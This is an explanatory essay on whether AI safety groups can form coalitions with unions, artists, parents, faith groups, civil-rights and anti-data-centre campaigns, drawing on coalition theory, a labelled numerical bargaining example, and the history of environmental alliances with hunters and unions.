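# Coalitions between AI safety and other advocacy movements

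## The movements involved and what each wants from AI policy

Many groups now campaign for limits on artificial intelligence (AI), but they rank its dangers differently. Some fear that a future system could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. Others want to protect jobs, children, artists' incomes, civil rights or a town's water supply. These groups increasingly lobby the same legislators, sometimes for the same law, which raises the question of whether they can campaign together and what each would lose by doing so.

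AI safety is the research and advocacy community mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Many of its members worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. They particularly fear superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. AI ethics is a separate community mainly concerned with harm from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Others use these terms more loosely. When the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, launched its AI programme in October 2025, it called for "worker-centered AI safety" with jobs and working conditions chiefly in mind.

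A coalition is a set of separate organisations that coordinate action on one or more shared demands, which are policies that each group wants for its own reasons, as a step towards its own top priority. In May 2026, for example, 40 organisations wrote to Congress that federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter rules. Most signatories were unions, workers' groups and civil-rights groups. But the list in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) also includes Encode AI, a youth-founded advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and that signed after the letter had gone to Congress. The letter's argument is entirely about workers, covering surveillance by employers, discrimination, privacy and economic security. By signing, the two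 groups gained allies on state lawmaking and put their names to a case that leaves out loss of human control, the danger the Future of Life Institute considers gravest.

### The possible partners

Unions want workers to have a say in how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, which represents nearly 15 million workers, lists stronger bargaining rights over new technology first among its priorities in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

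Performers and artists want control over their work and their likenesses, and payment for both. In *Support the NO FAKES Act*, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA asks Congress to give all Americans the right to control their own voice and likeness. Musicians, through the Human Artistry Campaign, want AI companies to buy licences for the works they use to build their systems. The New York musicians' union set out this position in Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026).

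Parents' and child-safety groups worry mostly about chatbots. The National Parents Union, a network of more than 1,800 parent organisations, published its demands in *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026). Grieving parents have also lobbied Congress in person, as Axios reported in *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

Faith groups start from human dignity. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI in May 2026. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, on the website of the American Catholic bishops (USCCB), reports his warning that AI must be "disarmed." The ERLC, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptists, takes a similar starting point in *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity*.

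Civil-rights organisations and AI ethics researchers object to automated decisions that discriminate. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national groups, stated its position in *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, works more broadly on the power of the technology industry, and addresses the industry's construction of data centres in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

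Opponents of data centres, where companies train and run AI, object to the centres' use of electricity and water. The environmental group Food & Water Watch got more than 520 organisations to back a national halt to construction (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

Populists of left and right present AI as a contest between ordinary people and powerful companies. On the left, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) formally defended state AI laws, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop new data centres until safeguards exist, as Common Dreams reported. On the right, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Releases New Report on Protecting Children from AI Chatbots* (2026) centres AI policy on parental authority, and Senator Josh Hawley has a bill to keep chatbots away from under-18s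 altogether.

PauseAI US, one of the AI safety movement's own campaign groups, wants a pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people across most intellectual work. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer that the group welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for concern (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*).

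| Movement | Top priority | Main demands | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control | A pause on AGI; federal law as a minimum that states may exceed | PauseAI US, in its director's words to Transformer, for the pause; Future of Life Institute, as signatory of the Economic Policy Institute letter, for state laws |
| Unions | Workers' say over how employers use AI | Bargaining before adoption; testing before and during use; liability with heavy financial penalties | AFL-CIO |
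| Performers and artists | Control of, and pay for, human work and likeness | A right to one's own voice and likeness; removal of unauthorised replicas; licences for training on creative work | SAG-AFTRA for the first two; Human Artistry Campaign, in Allegro, for licences |
| Parents and child safety | Protecting children and parents' rights | Age verification; parental control of chatbot topics; a duty of care, with stronger state laws kept | National Parents Union |
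| Faith groups | Human dignity | "Disarming" AI; regulation that curbs technological power | Catholic Church, on the USCCB site |
| Civil rights and AI ethics | Ending discrimination and other present harms | Independent bias audits; liability for discriminatory effects; no federal block on state laws | The Leadership Conference |
| Opponents of data centres | Water, energy costs, climate and public health | A national halt to new hyperscale data centres; support for state and local halts | Food & Water Watch |
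| Populist left | Civil-rights and consumer protection against the industry | No federal block on state AI laws, whether by preemption or by moratorium | Congressional Progressive Caucus |
| Populist right | Parental authority | Custodial accounts for children; regular child-safety disclosures by companies | America First Policy Institute |

### Where the demands overlap

The demand with the widest support is to keep state AI laws. Its opponents favour preemption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making their own rules. The AFL-CIO (2025) urged House members in November 2025 to keep preemption out of the annual defence bill, arguing that it would undo AI legislation already passed by about 40 states. The Leadership Conference and the National Parents Union want preemption kept out of any federal bill. In a joint letter, Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the National Center on Sexual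 Exploitation and others welcomed federal action provided that states kept their authority to protect residents. The AI Now Institute makes the same demand in its recommendation *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*. Groups can easily share this demand because they do not have to agree on what the states should enact. A union that wants a law on workplace surveillance and a parents' group that wants a law on chatbots would both lose if Congress blocked states from passing those laws.

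Even so, one prominent union came close to breaking ranks. In March 2026 the White House published a national AI framework that would preempt state rules, and SAG-AFTRA welcomed it. TheWrap's headline, *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, overstates the union's position, since the actors "strongly support" only the part that asks Congress for a law against digital replicas. But they didn't object to preemption in the remarks TheWrap quoted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* reports that the White House included protection for voice and likeness but left out workplace safety and discrimination. The actors could get their top priority from a package that gave other workers little. An opponent of state laws can split a coalition by meeting one member's demand and ignoring the rest.

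Several rows also include company liability, and the details are more alike than the different wording suggests. The Leadership Conference wants disparate impact liability, under which a company answers for a system that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it, because victims can almost never prove that an AI developer meant to discriminate. The National Parents Union criticises a federal child-safety bill, H.R. 7757, for a similar reason. It says the bill would make companies responsible only if they knew a user was a child or wilfully ignored the fact, and would remove the duty of care, the ordinary legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Both organisations want to stop companies from benefiting from ignorance. The AFL-CIO also wants large financial penalties to deter unsafe systems and compensate the people they hurt.

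Testing is a looser point of agreement. The AFL-CIO wants employers' systems tested before and during use, though its principles do not specify an outside tester. The Leadership Conference asks for independent audits of systems that affect housing, jobs, credit, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights argues in its *AI Civil Rights Act* that "internal checks aren't enough". AI safety advocates helped put red-teaming, which means attacking or probing a system to find dangerous behaviour, into the European Union's AI Act of 2024, according to Transformer. A bias audit instead compares how a system treats different groups of people, for example whether a hiring tool rejects qualified Black applicants more often. Passing one test does not mean a model would pass the other, so a model that passes a bias audit could still help an attacker build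 a weapon. Groups that campaign together for "independent testing" would therefore have to write at least two kinds of test into the bill to address both partners' concerns.

Other demands come from a single movement. Only unions put collective bargaining first, and only the America First Policy Institute asks for custodial accounts. In bargaining with the studios, SAG-AFTRA also seeks a fee on "synthetic" performers that would make them as expensive as human actors. Fortune (2026) reported that the fee is nicknamed the "Tilly tax", after an AI-generated actress. Artists and the wider union federation both support consent for training on creative work but differ on the means. The AFL-CIO wants protections that guarantee explicit consent and payment, whereas SAG-AFTRA agreed with the White House that the courts could settle disputes over training without new legislation.

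Environmentalists, the AI Now Institute and the sponsors of the Sanders bill all want a halt to data centres. This puts them at odds with unions that hope to build the centres, an interest Axios noted in *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

Only one movement demands a pause on AGI, and many AI safety advocates consider that demand the most important. Other groups sometimes use similar language. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's union federation, said at the AFL-CIO launch that unregulated AI poses "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Yet the federation's eight priorities include no limit on how capable AI may become. If every widely shared demand were met, companies could still build superintelligence, subject to lawsuits, audits and whatever the states enacted. AI safety advocates disagree about whether such rules would slow the companies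 enough to matter.

### From private advice to public campaigning

For years AI safety advocates deliberately avoided mass politics, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race towards superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Instead they took jobs in AI companies, advised governments and wrote for one another. This approach had results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules, Britain set up an institute to evaluate advanced models, and safety researchers won computing resources inside the companies. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry. Some advocates concluded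 that private access would not be enough. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, among them Michael Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's London offices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to start the field, turned to books and public speaking, and in February 2026 he and its president, Nate Soares, met Senator Sanders. Protests remained small. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, attended one in March 2026 outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, an AI company.

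The wider public came to the issue by other routes, including children's use of chatbots and the building of data centres. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written for Waging Nonviolence in June 2025 by a researcher at the protest research group Social Change Lab, argued that strikes by Hollywood writers, walkouts at Google and campaigns against facial recognition had never become one movement, and that people enjoyed their new AI tools and found the risks abstract. Over the next year the harms became more concrete to many families. In a National Parents Union survey of 1,511 public-school parents, 56% said their child already used chatbots. Parents took AI companies to court, and towns faced applications for data centres. *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) announced that Food & Water Watch had gathered some 230 organisations behind a halt to construction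 in December 2025. Six months later it had more than twice as many. The number of organisations that will sign a letter is weaker evidence of public support than turnout or votes would be, but support for a halt is clearly growing.

Industry lobbying did the most to give these separate grievances a common target. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban then tried several times to attach it to the defence bill, and when that failed President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The Leadership Conference (2025) condemned the order the same day as a "free pass for tech companies". Unions, parents' groups and progressive members of Congress had already fought the proposed ban. By April 2026 the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, was promising to make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterm elections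 (Ryan 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). AI dominated much of the federation's convention in June, where leaders of its 65 unions called on politicians to regulate it, Axios reported.

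## When groups with different goals gain from working together

The unions, parents' groups and progressive members of Congress who fought the ban on state AI laws never had to agree on why state laws matter. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a concrete decision while still disagreeing about the principles behind it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how lawyers and judges with no common theory of justice can still agree on who should win a case and on a narrow reason for the result. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to a more particular question. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability.

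A coalition formed to achieve a particular result can admit anyone who wants that result, whatever their reasons. It holds together while the result is in doubt and has no obvious purpose afterwards. It is also vulnerable to partial concessions. If Congress offered to exempt only state laws on children's chatbots from preemption, the opponents of preemption would have to decide which laws matter most, a question they had avoided in order to work together.

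In *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (2019), the philosopher Amy Berg is more hopeful about the long run. She argues that people who disagree about what an ideal society looks like can still use such agreements to make progress over time. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas make a similar case for AI policy in a paper listed in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021).

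### Agreeing only on a word

Other alliances form around a word that their members understand differently. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, calls these conflationary alliances in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). He drew the idea from conversations between 2008 and 2018, in which he asked dozens of people, mostly academics, whether they were conscious and pressed them to describe exactly what they meant. From the about thirty conversations he remembered, he listed 17 different answers, ranging from introspection to the sense of where one's limbs are. More than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised, yet nearly all of them valued consciousness.

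Critch believes the alliance is large because of confusion over what "conscious" means. Anyone who values any of the 17 things people mean by it can agree that "conscious beings deserve protection", so each extra meaning brings in more people. A precise definition would split them into factions. Alliances whose terms stay vague therefore tend to last longer, whether or not anyone intends this.

Critch's evidence about consciousness is thin. He took few notes, relied on memory and steered people away from general words such as "awareness" and "experience". Some readers objected that those words may be what everyone had in common. But his account of how vague words hold alliances together could be right even if consciousness is a poor example. He mentions "safety" and "alignment" (roughly, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as other possible cases, without arguing for them.

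The word "safety" could plausibly bring together groups with different goals, given that the AFL-CIO campaigns for "worker-centered AI safety". A rally for AI safety could attract people who want to stop superintelligence and people who want to keep their jobs, and each group could leave believing the other shared its goal. They would discover the misunderstanding when somebody had to write a bill, and the bill might ignore the concerns of a group that wasn't involved in drafting it.

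Vague agreement can be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on particular practices from agreement on abstract phrases such as freedom of speech, and considers abstract phrases crucial to making constitutions. People who write a constitution usually know that they disagree about what a phrase covers, and they can leave courts to work it out. Members of a conflationary alliance often don't know that they disagree, and no court will settle what their slogan means. Partners can find out which kind of agreement they have by each writing down what they think the demand would require and comparing answers. This will do no harm if they agree on a decision, but if they agree only on a word, it may end the alliance before they have worked on it for a year.

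### Trading support

Groups that want different decisions can trade. Legislators do this by logrolling, in which each side backs the other's bill. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord explains how such bargains can leave both sides better off by their own moral standards. He imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a large gain, without changing their moral views.

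Their disagreement makes the trade possible. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that divisive beliefs, which most people see as a barrier between political camps, can be a source of gains for both. Even direct opponents can sometimes trade. In another of Ord's examples, one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a group that defends gun rights and another plans to give $1,000 to a group that wants gun control. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which each of them admires. An advocacy group's best trading partner may therefore have very different priorities, provided that each side can meet the other's main demand without giving up much that it values.

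A bargain also has to leave each party better off, by its own standards, than it would expect to be without a deal. Ord gives an example of cooperation that fails this test. Two people could get much more done on a Sunday afternoon by working on one project together, but each values the other's project so much less than their own that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. If they face this choice every week, they can take turns. If they face it only once, they can toss a coin, or the person whose project they choose can redirect some charitable giving to the other's cause. Two advocacy groups with enough staff for one joint campaign a year are in much the same position. They could campaign for one group's bill this year and the other's next year, if the group that goes first can be trusted to help with the second campaign.

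Ord warns that a trade is guaranteed to improve things only by the standards of those who make it. If a safety group won a union's support for tests of dangerous capabilities by agreeing to drop bias audits, both might be satisfied, but civil-rights groups would be worse off.

### Effort, size and money

Groups that find a good bargain may still not do the work it requires. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law benefits people whether or not they campaigned for it. In a large group, one member's effort hardly changes the outcome, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others, which Olson called free riding. The group may then fail to act even though every member would gain. Olson expected effective action mainly from small groups, especially where one member gains enough to justify doing all the work alone, and from organisations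 that offer benefits only to members, as a union does with insurance. He also expected the member with the most at stake to do more than its share.

Olson's argument helps explain why it is easier to collect hundreds of signatures than to find a few groups willing to lobby for months. It fits economic interests better than it fits churches or people who fear extinction, many of whom give their time because they think it is right. But even committed organisations have limited staff, so a safety group that cares far more about audits than its partners do should expect to do most of the work on them.

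In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that well-informed politicians will form coalitions just large enough to win. He was considering contests in which the winners take what the losers lose and can divide it as they like, so each extra member takes a share without adding to the winnings. If politicians are unsure whether they have enough members, they will recruit a few more as insurance. On this view, a coalition drops its surplus members once it is sure of winning.

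Whether this applies to AI policy depends on what the alliance demands. An alliance against federal preemption can admit any group that wants to join, because its members don't have to divide the right of states to make their own laws. An alliance built on a package of favours is harder to expand, because each new partner wants its own clause, and each clause takes time and may lose votes. A small safety group in such an alliance can count on keeping its place only if the bill would fail without it.

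Some partners also stand to make money from a rule that others support on principle. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described these pairings in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned for laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle later made a stronger claim in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), that lasting social regulation emerges when both kinds of supporter want it. The Baptists give politicians a moral case to make in public, and the bootleggers provide money. Bootleggers can also rely on the Baptists to make sure officials enforce the law.

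The two sides differ over details, since bootleggers want the shops closed on Sundays but would lose customers if Sunday drinking were banned too. Yandle's best example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly equipment that cleans exhaust gases, even if the station burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. So did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, which would otherwise have lost more business to cleaner coal from the west.

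Other cases are weaker. Yandle notes that when courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81%. This is evidence that the company benefited, but it doesn't establish that the company's support got the owl protected.

Yandle says a partner's support can end because of new technology, population shifts, changes in costs, or new information about who really gains. By his account, AT&T's telephone monopoly weakened partly because microwave and satellite links opened a more promising business that the rules barred telephone companies from entering. Companies can also leave an alliance against regulation. In 1998, Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed the Kyoto agreement on greenhouse gases. Friends of the Earth credited public pressure, but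 Yandle pointed out that Shell was promoting natural gas in countries that relied on coal.

In AI policy, the bootlegger might be a large company that can afford audits its smaller rivals can't. Yandle would probably include some unions, since he wrote that both labour and industry want protection from competition and technological change. The actors' proposed fee on synthetic performers fits that description, though the actors are open about their purpose and many people would think the fee fair. A safety group can accept such partners but should read the definitions and exemptions closely, because a partner with money at stake will focus on them. The group may also need to change its public argument after an election. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory, found the same pairings in every administration its author had known, but the moral arguments that succeeded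 varied dramatically between administrations.

### Whether interests can hold an alliance together

Bargains of this sort rest on interests, which change, and the philosopher John Rawls considered this a basic weakness in a constitution. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) compared two ways a divided society might hold together. In a modus vivendi, each side accepts the terms because they suit its interests, and stability depends on luck. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposed religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each on moral grounds. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that support for those principles should then survive a shift in political power, because it doesn't depend on people's own advantage.

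Rawls was writing about institutions that must last for generations, and he didn't claim that an overlapping consensus is always possible. A campaign for one bill needs much less, but his distinction between an overlapping consensus and a modus vivendi still helps to sort the possible partners of AI safety groups. Catholics and Southern Baptists disagree about much of theology, but both object to some uses of AI on grounds of human dignity, and they could support a limit on AI for reasons that each holds deeply. A union that backs audits in return for help with its own bill has made a modus vivendi. Rawls would expect it to leave when the bargain no longer serves its interests.

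Other theorists think that interests can do more to sustain cooperation. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties accept defeat in an election when they expect to do better by competing again than by rebelling. Ord makes a related point about moral trade. A single exchange can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. But if the parties deal with each other repeatedly, can check that the other has kept its word, and don't know which deal will be the last, each has a reason to cooperate so that the arrangement continues.

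### A worked example

The strength of that reason depends on what each side stands to gain. In an example with invented numbers, a safety group wants a bill that requires audits of advanced AI systems, and a union wants a bill that requires employers to give notice of layoffs caused by AI. The safety group values the audit bill at 8 and the layoff-notice bill at 1. The union values them at 2 and 8. In each legislative session, a bill has a 0.2 chance of passing if one group backs it and 0.5 if both do. Coalition work reduces each group's payoff by 1.

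A group's expected value from a session is the value it puts on each bill times that bill's chance of passing, added across both bills, minus any coalition cost. If each group backs only its own bill, the safety group expects 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the union expects 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.0. If both groups back both bills, the safety group expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 3.5, and the union expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 4.0. Both expect about twice as much, though neither values the other's bill any more than before.

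| What happens in one session | Chance of audits | Chance of layoff notice | Safety group expects | Union expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each backs only its own bill | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Both back both bills | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Union accepts help but gives none | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Safety group accepts help but gives none | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Union accepts an opponent's offer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
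| Safety group accepts an opponent's offer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |

The third and fourth rows show free riding as Olson described it. Either group would do slightly better in a single session by accepting help without giving any, which makes the bargain a prisoner's dilemma.

The fifth row shows a bigger temptation to leave the alliance. An opponent of audits, perhaps an AI company with influence in the legislature, offers to give the union's layoff-notice bill a 0.9 chance of passing if the union drops the audit bill. The union would then expect 0.9 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, nearly twice what it expects from the alliance. The White House framework that SAG-AFTRA welcomed, with its protection for voices and likenesses, was roughly this kind of offer, and some unions have made their own agreements with AI companies.

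Suppose that accepting ends the alliance for good. The union gets 7.6 once and 2.0 in every later session, because the opponent has no reason to keep paying after the alliance has broken up. If it refuses, it gets 4.0 in every session. Let δ (delta) be the weight that the union gives to each session relative to the one before, so that at δ = 0.9 a gain next session counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now. The union does at least as well by staying if

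4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 7.6 + 2δ / (1 − δ)

which works out as δ ≥ 3.6 / 5.6, or about 0.64. A union that gives the next session less than 0.64 of the weight of this one should take the offer. Ordinary free riding is much easier to deter. By the same method, the union needs a weight of only 0.17 to do its share, and the safety group needs 0.29. In this example an alliance that copes easily with lazy partners could still break up over one good outside offer.

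A group can also gain from an alliance when it dislikes its partner's bill, up to a limit. Call the safety group's value for the layoff-notice bill *v*. The alliance raises each bill's chance by 0.3 and costs 1, so the safety group gains 0.3 × 8 + 0.3*v* − 1, which is more than zero as long as *v* is above about −4.7. The group could therefore help pass a law it considers harmful and still gain, provided the harm is less than about 60% of the good it expects from audits. A union bill to subsidise data centres might fall below that limit for people who believe more computing power brings superintelligence closer. People who think it wrong in itself to support a harmful law won't accept this reasoning. Ord observes that such moral limits rule out some trades but leave many others open.

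### What the example leaves out

The two groups in the example deal only with each other. Real unions and safety groups have other partners, who notice when somebody breaks a promise. If deserting the safety group also reduced the union's gains from its dealings with others by 0.5 a session, the weight needed to keep it loyal would fall from 0.64 to 0.59. The effect would be larger if the union depended on many allies, but smaller if those allies didn't care about audits either.

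The example also assumes that the safety group never forgives. That may be hard to sustain, since the group loses 1.7 in every session without the union and so has good reason to take it back. If the union expects a break of only one session, it will desert even if it is perfectly patient, because it would collect 7.6 and then 2.0 instead of 4.0 twice. A break of two sessions is just enough to keep a perfectly patient union loyal. A small movement with few other allies may struggle to make such a threat believable.

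Political promises are also vaguer than "back the bill". A union could sign a letter for audits and then never raise them with a legislator, or agree to remove them in a negotiation and say it had no choice. Ord uses the term "factual trust" for confidence that the other side has done what it promised. Two legislators trading votes can secure it more easily, since they need to trust each other only until both have voted.

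Ord thinks another kind of trust, counterfactual trust, is harder to secure. Each side needs to know that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. The union puts some value on audits, so it might have supported them anyway, in which case the safety group gained nothing from the deal. Contracts can't settle what somebody would otherwise have done. Ord suggests short deals between people who know each other's character, which favours groups whose staff have worked together before.

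People in a union also have different values. Its leaders may value audits at 2 because they expect the alliance to be useful, while many members value them at zero or resent the time spent on them. Members can vote the leaders out, and the next leaders may feel no obligation to a bargain they didn't make. Safety groups have a similar problem if their supporters gave money to prevent extinction and then find the group lobbying on layoff notices. Leaders who expect to be in office for only one more session may also care less about the future than the organisation does.

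Urgency has much the same effect. Suppose the opponent makes the safety group a matching offer of audits with a 0.9 chance if it abandons the union. The group would expect 7.4 from accepting, and would refuse only if it put a weight of at least about 0.70 on the next session. Suppose also that it cares about the future as much as the present, but sees a one-in-three chance each session that superintelligence will arrive before the next and make further bargains pointless. That lowers its effective weight to 0.67, so it accepts. A union whose members expect to lose their jobs this year has a similar reason to take what it can get now.

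Partners can anticipate this. Moral seriousness may not reassure them, because Ord notes that people who judge acts only by their consequences will usually think it right to break a deal that nobody can enforce, if their reputation won't suffer. A safety group that believes human survival is at stake could reason in exactly that way. A cautious union and a cautious safety group would therefore each ask for their own bill to pass first. They could put both demands in a single bill, so that neither group gets what it wants first. If that bill had the same 0.5 chance of passing, each group would expect to gain as much as it does from two separate bills, but the opponent would try to have the audits amended out.

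## How environmental groups allied with unions, hunters and companies

American environmental groups have made bargains like these for about a century, with hunters who wanted ducks to shoot, unions that wanted construction work and companies that wanted favourable rules. Some of the bargains have lasted for generations, while others collapsed once a partner had a better offer.

### Hunters and anglers

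Hunters and anglers were organised conservationists long before the modern environmental movement. Anglers founded the Izaak Walton League in Chicago in 1922, and the National Wildlife Federation, founded in 1936, recruited hunting clubs across the country. Hunters mainly wanted game, while other conservationists wanted wild animals to survive for their own sake. Both needed marshes, forests and clean streams, so they could campaign for habitat together without agreeing on whether hunting was acceptable.

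Congress wrote the shared interests of hunters and conservationists into law. Since 1934, waterfowl hunters have had to buy a federal "duck stamp", which pays for wetland refuges. The Pittman–Robertson Act of 1937 gives state wildlife agencies the proceeds of a tax on sporting guns and ammunition, provided the states also reserve their hunting-licence fees for those agencies. Both laws are still in force, probably in part because the arrangement requires little trust. Hunters pay whenever they buy ammunition, so conservationists don't have to rely on them to join each new campaign. The drawback for conservationists who don't hunt is that a state with more licensed hunters gets more money, which gives its agency a reason to favour deer and ducks over animals that nobody hunts.

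A later alliance with commercial fishermen followed the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the National Audubon Society joined fishermen, oystermen, restaurants, shipping firms and builders to support the RESTORE Act of 2012, which reserved 80% of the fines from the spill for restoring wetlands and reviving the region's economy. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, EDF executive Eric Pooley cited the law as proof that bipartisan compromise was still possible. This compromise was unusually easy, though, because BP was paying and the partners only had to agree on how to spend the money.

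### Unions, from Seattle to Keystone XL

Unions and environmentalists have worked together more than their reputation for fighting over jobs suggests. *They Reach an Audience We Do Not*, a history dissertation, argues that the two movements cooperated consistently between 1970 and 1985 on economic development, energy and workplace safety. In the early 1980s, Richard Kazis and Richard Grossman's book *Fear at Work* argued that the movements also had common enemies. According to The Nation, the book described how business associations attacked labour and environmental regulation together.

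Steelworkers and forest activists allied in the late 1990s against a common opponent, the corporation Maxxam. It controlled both Kaiser Aluminum, which had locked out its unionised workers, and Pacific Lumber, which was cutting ancient redwoods in California. In 1999 the two campaigns formed the Alliance for Sustainable Jobs and the Environment.

In November 1999, tens of thousands of people protested in Seattle against a meeting of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade between countries. Unions wanted trade agreements to include labour standards. Environmentalists objected to WTO decisions such as a 1998 ruling against the way the United States restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles. Both groups opposed new trade talks on the existing terms, but they had no joint leadership. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, ran its own rally and march, while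 other activists planned street blockades. Protesters dressed as turtles marched with the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. The meeting ended without agreement, but the protests were only part of the reason. Governments were already divided over farm subsidies, and many poorer countries rejected the labour standards that American unions wanted.

The Teamsters and environmentalists had opposed the WTO together, but by 2001 the Teamsters were lobbying for oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, which environmentalists had defended for decades. Opposing the WTO hadn't required either side to take a position on oil.

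The Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers launched a more permanent coalition in 2006, the BlueGreen Alliance, to campaign for public investment in green jobs, such as work on renewable energy. Nine of the largest AFL-CIO unions took part, according to Higgins in *Keystone driving Big Labor's green schism wider*. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), which represents construction workers, joined in late 2008. Its president, Terry O'Sullivan, told a conference a few months later that corporations had for too long made people "choose jobs or choose the earth".

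In 2009 LIUNA also became part of a second partnership, with the oil and gas industry. *Labor Pains, Evergreen* (Laskow) describes how the AFL-CIO's building trades department, which included LIUNA, set up a joint committee with the industry to protect jobs and campaign on laws that might restrict drilling. The union could belong to both alliances as long as neither required it to choose between them.

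Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada's tar sands towards the Gulf coast, made the alliance choose between climate campaigners, who wanted to keep that oil in the ground, and LIUNA, which wanted to build the pipeline. Opponents calculated that it would create only 35 permanent jobs. The union's legislative director, Dave Mallino, told Laskow that counting jobs this way dismissed the nature of his members' work. Construction workers move from one temporary job to the next, and they need a minimum number of hours to get health insurance.

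The BlueGreen Alliance took no position on the Keystone XL pipeline, but its members disagreed about it. Common Dreams' *Dirty vs. Green Jobs* (2012) reports that six unions joined the Sierra Club and other environmental groups in backing President Obama's decision to refuse a permit. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA) left the alliance in January 2012. In a statement, the union called the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council "job killers" and complained that some of the unions backing the refusal had no jobs at stake. It put unemployment among construction workers at 16% (LIUNA, 2012).

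O'Sullivan still said he supported climate legislation, and LIUNA claimed to have backed tighter carbon limits than other unions or the Obama administration had. The two sides still shared this demand, but his members no longer gained anything from it, because Congress had failed to pass a climate bill and the money for green jobs from the 2009 economic stimulus had run out. Oil companies could offer work much sooner. LIUNA's decision resembles the earlier example of a union that deserts its ally for a better outside offer, except that LIUNA already had a relationship with the industry that made the offer.

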